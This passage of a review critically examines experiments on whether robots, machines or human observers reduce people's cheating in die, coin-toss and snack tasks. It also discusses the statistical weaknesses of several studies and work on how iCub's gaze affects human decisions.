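The cheating index was 0.286 for people working alone, 0.201 with the human and 0.199 with the robot. The gap between the first group and the other two amounts to about seven wrong answers in 84 rounds, worth about 65 cents. Hoffman and colleagues combined the human and robot groups and compared them with the people who were alone, which gave p = 0.05 one-tailed, or about 0.10 two-tailed. If the groups had similar variance, comparing only the robot group with the people who were alone would give a two-tailed p of about 0.15. The study's other measure of cheating, the drop in accuracy when one side paid more, showed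 no difference between the groups (p = 0.9). People cheated about as much with the robot as with the human, but it isn't clear that either reduced cheating much.

Guilt ratings after the task averaged 2.42 out of 7 with the human, 2.20 alone and 1.50 with the robot. The difference between human and robot was borderline (p = 0.05), and the overall comparison of the three groups was not significant (p = 0.122). People thought the robot had looked at them 46% of the time and the human 27%, although both followed the same schedule. A robot's gaze may be more noticeable. But the experiment had no condition with a robot that didn't look at people, so it can't separate the effect of the robot's gaze from the effect of its presence.

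Petisca, Esteves and Paiva (2019), in *Cheating with robots*, used a task that left no proof of cheating. Players predicted in their heads whether the higher number would be on the top or bottom of a virtual die, threw it, and only then reported their prediction. Honest players should be right about half the time. If players misreport a share m of their failed predictions, their success rate is 0.5 + 0.5m, so twice the success rate minus one gives an estimate of m.

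The 72 participants made 20 throws each and could win €5. Those who played alone reported a success rate of 0.59, which implies they misreported about 18% of their failures. With a silent robot head that followed them with its gaze, the rate was 0.53 (about 6% of failures misreported). With a robot that also gave instructions and announced the halfway point, it was 0.58 (about 16%).

Petisca and colleagues conclude that the silent robot inhibited cheating and the talking one did not, because the silent robot's group was the only one whose average was not significantly above 0.5 (p = 0.192). But the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.355), and the 95% confidence interval for the silent robot's group, about 0.48 to 0.59, includes the average for the talking robot's group.

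The 0.5 baseline is also doubtful. Every player got the same sequence of throws, and the higher number was on the bottom in 12 of the 20. An honest player who always chose the top would be right 40% of the time, and four participants did this. If honest players chose the top 60% of the time, their expected success rate would be 0.48, and the silent robot's group would be significantly above that.

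Petisca and colleagues suggest that talking made the robot's limits obvious, so that players realised it could not catch them. This would fit the strategic explanation of the iCub result. However, the silent robot also sat beside the player, where it could see the computer screen, while the talking robot sat opposite. Players felt about equally watched by both, but a robot that can see the screen might still seem more likely to catch them.

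### A robot that reacts to cheating

Petisca (2020), in *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours*, later tested a robot that did notice cheating. At a Swedish university, 123 people played a similar game of 48 throws. Anyone who reached 210 points won a second cinema ticket. One third played alone, and the rest played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot that spoke after throws 12, 24 and 36.

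Pepper made only neutral remarks to half of these players, such as that the game was fun. With the other half, it responded to the score. If they made 52 points or more in 12 throws, which an honest player has about a 5% chance of doing, Pepper said that they seemed to be guessing most of the highest numbers or were unusually lucky, or told them not to be a cheater.

People cheated a lot in all three groups. The reported success rate was 0.74 for people playing alone, 0.69 with the neutral robot and 0.64 with the reactive one, and the overall difference was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The groups' reported rates changed differently over the game (p = 0.036). In the last 12 throws, players with the reactive robot reported a success rate of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for the neutral robot (p = 0.018). That implies players misreported about 20% of their failures with the reactive robot and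 44% with the neutral one. Petisca picked this comparison after seeing where the groups diverged, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence a little, even against the stricter threshold of 0.025 that Petisca set.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to iCub's look after a lie, because the robot's response depended on what the player had done. But Pepper's gaze followed the same pattern in both robot conditions, so its words must have made the difference. Telling someone not to be a cheater shows awareness of what they did, but it also accuses them and reminds them that cheating is wrong.

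Petisca thinks players had little reason to fear punishment, since they knew nobody could prove they had cheated. The remarks may have threatened their self-image as honest people or made them worry about how they looked to others, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Players did not feel significantly more monitored by the reactive robot than by the neutral one.

In one of two other experiments in the thesis, people who played at home cheated as much with a video of a robot looking at them as they did alone. In the other, the reactive robot had no greater effect on honesty when players had first played a cooperative game with a robot that used "we" and "us" to describe them as a team. If players had become more honest because they cared what the robot thought of them, a friendlier relationship might have strengthened the effect.

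### Snacks in a student common area

For *Let's Be Honest* (2016), Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues put a tray of sweets marked "Reserved" on a table in a university common area and filmed what people did. In three sessions nobody sat at the table, in three an experimenter sat there reading and avoided eye contact, and in three a robot with an animated face stood beside the table, looking around at random.

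| Observer | Passers-by | Looked at the table | Took a snack | Snack-takers in each session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 308 | 106 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Human | 210 | 95 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Robot | 303 | 219 | 15 | 0, 2, 13 |

More people took snacks with the robot present than with no observer, but the robot also drew far more attention to the table. Of the people who looked, 7% took a snack with the robot present, 8% with no observer and 2% with the human present. Forlizzi and colleagues conclude that the robot did not deter anyone.

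Even that is uncertain, because 13 of the 15 people who took a snack in front of the robot did so in a single session. In the other two robot sessions, 2 of 171 passers-by took one, about the same rate as with the human. People often copied each other, so one person taking a snack could have led several others to take one, and the study effectively has three observations per condition rather than hundreds. Forlizzi and colleagues sensibly report no significance tests.

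People's comments are more informative. One student told a friend that the robot wasn't listening, so they could take a cookie. Another asked a friend to turn the robot around first, and the friend did. The request may have been a joke, but it only makes sense if which way the robot faced mattered to them somehow.

Forlizzi and colleagues suggest that people judged the robot by whether it could catch them and did not expect it to disapprove the way a human might. When the observer was human, people took almost no snacks, even though the observer did not look at anyone.

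### Cheating a machine and cheating a person

The largest of these studies, *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), included two experiments with 848 people in total and used no robot in the usual sense. In the main experiment, 468 students in Switzerland tossed a coin ten times at home and earned 2 Swiss francs for each success they reported. They reported to an experimenter by voice call or text chat, through an online form, or to an automated phone system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

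By the same calculation as for the die game, people misreported 7.6% of their unsuccessful tosses when they called a person and 23.4% when they filled in the form. The claim that people cheat machines three times as much comes from these two rates. The rate was 11.8% by text chat with a person and 20.2% with the recorded voice. People cheated significantly more with the recorded voice than on a live call (p = 0.025) and about as much as with the form (p = 0.900).

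Maréchal and colleagues summarise this as more cheating towards machines "regardless of whether the machine is equipped with human features". The only human feature they tested was a voice. Their machine had no face, body or gaze, and it could not respond to what people reported. They tested it in 2014, so it was also very different from a modern conversational system.

The phone system result is compatible with a robot's gaze having some effect, because Schellen and colleagues compared two behaviours of the same robot. People could lie to a robot far more than to a person and still lie a little less after the robot looked at them. The phone system result does count against the idea that any human-like cue will make people treat a machine as an audience.

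Maréchal and colleagues also have the best evidence on why people are more honest with other people than with machines. Everyone tossed the coin in private, so nobody could prove that a given person had cheated. An honest person has a 5.5% chance of eight or more successes. In the human conditions, 8.4% of people reported that many, compared with 20.9% in the machine conditions. Reports of six or seven, which look less suspicious, were about equally common in both. People seem to have avoided telling another person a result that would make them look like a cheat.

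People who described themselves as averse to risk did not cheat significantly less, and their caution made no significant difference to how they responded to a human. If fear of a penalty were restraining people, it should have held back the cautious ones most. Self-rated caution is a rough measure, so this is modest evidence that a human audience can restrain cheating even when people have nothing to lose except their reputation.

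In the second experiment, 380 people chose whether to report their next set of tosses to a person or a form. People were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had claimed in an earlier round. People who want to cheat may therefore seek out machines, which would be a problem for a shop that lets customers choose between a robot and a cashier.

Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) compared humans and robots more directly in *Can Robots Trust Us?*, in which people played a coin-toss game with a human, a humanoid avatar on a screen and a machine-like robot. The researchers also varied the size of the partner's pupils, using contact lenses for the human, because earlier research had found that people were more honest with partners who had large pupils.

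In their preliminary results, 200 Europeans were more honest towards the human than towards the artificial partners. Large pupils seemed to widen this gap, and small pupils to narrow it. In Japan, 75 participants were about equally dishonest towards all three partners, apart from a slight difference between the human and the avatar when their pupils were small. Diana and colleagues give no effect sizes or significance tests, so these patterns may change. If the patterns hold up, people are not universally more honest towards humans, and details of an artificial partner's eyes may affect honesty in some settings.

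### Robot gaze in other decisions

Wykowska's group has stronger evidence that iCub's gaze affects people than that it makes them honest. In a 2021 study by Marwen Belkaid, Wykowska and colleagues, participants played Chicken sitting opposite iCub and looked at it before each move. The robot either made eye contact or avoided it, regardless of its own next move, and eye contact slowed participants' decisions.

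Kompatsiari (2022), in *Mutual gaze with a robot influences social decision-making*, describes a further analysis with a drift diffusion model, which assumes that people accumulate noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then decide. People may be slow because the evidence builds up slowly or because they require more of it. Direct gaze raised the threshold, so people waited for more evidence before deciding.

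This suggests another explanation for the honesty result. The look may simply have made people more cautious, and telling iCub the truth was the safe option. But caution would not explain why the look made no measurable difference after true answers.

Wykowska said in the World Economic Forum's *How a robot's gaze can affect the human brain* (2021) that the brain "processes the robot gaze as a social signal". According to the press release carried by Robohub, the delay may have occurred because people thought harder about what iCub would do, or because they had to work to ignore a distraction. Wykowska compares the situation to playing poker against a robot that looks at you while you are deciding. Only the first explanation necessarily involves treating iCub as an opponent with plans, since a flashing light can also be hard to ignore.

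Alpha activity, a brain rhythm often linked to suppressing irrelevant information, is a poor guide on its own to what the robot's look meant to people. Kompatsiari reports more synchronised alpha activity during direct gaze and interprets this as people suppressing the distracting look. Ciardo and Wykowska (2022), in *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations*, describe an earlier attention experiment in which alpha activity suggested that people suppressed irrelevant information less after direct gaze. Both interpretations could be right, because the tasks were different.

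Ciardo and Wykowska also summarise the 2021 honesty result, but without mentioning that the gaze effect appeared only after lies.

In *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat one of the group's gaze experiments, an attention task first run in Genoa, with another iCub in Singapore. The robot sat between two screens and either made eye contact or looked down. It then turned towards one screen, and a letter appeared on that screen or the other with equal probability. People usually identify the letter faster when it appears where the robot is looking.

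In Italy, this advantage was 14 milliseconds after eye contact and 5 without it. In Singapore, it was 17 and 11. Across both samples, eye contact significantly increased the advantage (p = 0.002), and nationality made no significant difference.

This is encouraging, but the significance test pooled the 35 new participants with the original 32 Italians, so a strong effect in Italy could make the combined result significant even if the Singapore result was weak. Testing the Singapore data separately would be a better check, especially as eye contact added only about 6 milliseconds there, compared with 9 in Italy.

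Marchesi and colleagues also report that eye contact did not change the advantage when iCub's face appeared only on a computer screen. This finding is more important for the honesty study, because Schellen and colleagues had justified their on-screen design by citing research in which pictures of social cues worked as substitutes for real ones.

### Where the results agree and clash

None of these experiments found people clearly more honest with a machine than with a human. People tended to be more honest with the human in the snack study, the Swiss coin tosses and the European part of the Leiden and Utrecht project, while Hoffman and colleagues' study and the Japanese results show little difference. People also seem to feel less guilt towards robots. In another of Petisca's studies, people said it was wrong to be dishonest towards a robot but expected to feel little guilt about it, partly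 because robots lack the necessary abilities.

A robot's apparent abilities may matter more than its friendliness. Petisca's reactive robot reduced cheating by the end of the game, but the neutral one apparently did not. Some people around the snack table looked for gaps in the robot's monitoring. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) found something similar for advice in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*. Participants estimated lengths and could then move their answers towards those of a human, iCub or a computer. The same algorithm actually produced all the partners' answers, but participants moved most towards iCub's. Zonca and colleagues attribute this to beliefs about the robot's competence, whereas social norms also affected how people responded to the human. Participants could not see their partner during the task, so a robot that looks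 at people might have more social influence than iCub did in this study.

This pattern fits both explanations of the iCub result, because a robot has to detect a lie before it can penalise or disapprove of it.

The results conflict on whether a robot's presence alone reduces cheating. Hoffman and colleagues report less cheating with a robot that only glanced around, while Forlizzi and colleagues saw no deterrent effect from a broadly similar one. Hoffman's participants were alone with the robot in a laboratory and had just received instructions from a researcher, whereas Forlizzi's were in a common area, often with friends, and could treat the robot as a game. These differences in setting could explain the conflicting results, but so could chance, given 20 people per group in one study and a single unusual session in the other.

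The results also conflict on whether a robot shown on a screen can influence people. Petisca's video of a robot did not reduce cheating, and eye contact with an on-screen iCub did not affect attention, yet Schellen and colleagues found their effect with an on-screen robot. Their iCub did appear to respond to each answer, and some participants thought the link was live. Schellen and colleagues propose a version with a physically present robot. This would test whether the screen matters, but only if it kept the comparison between direct and averted gaze. Of the honesty experiments with robots described here, only the 2021 study made that comparison.
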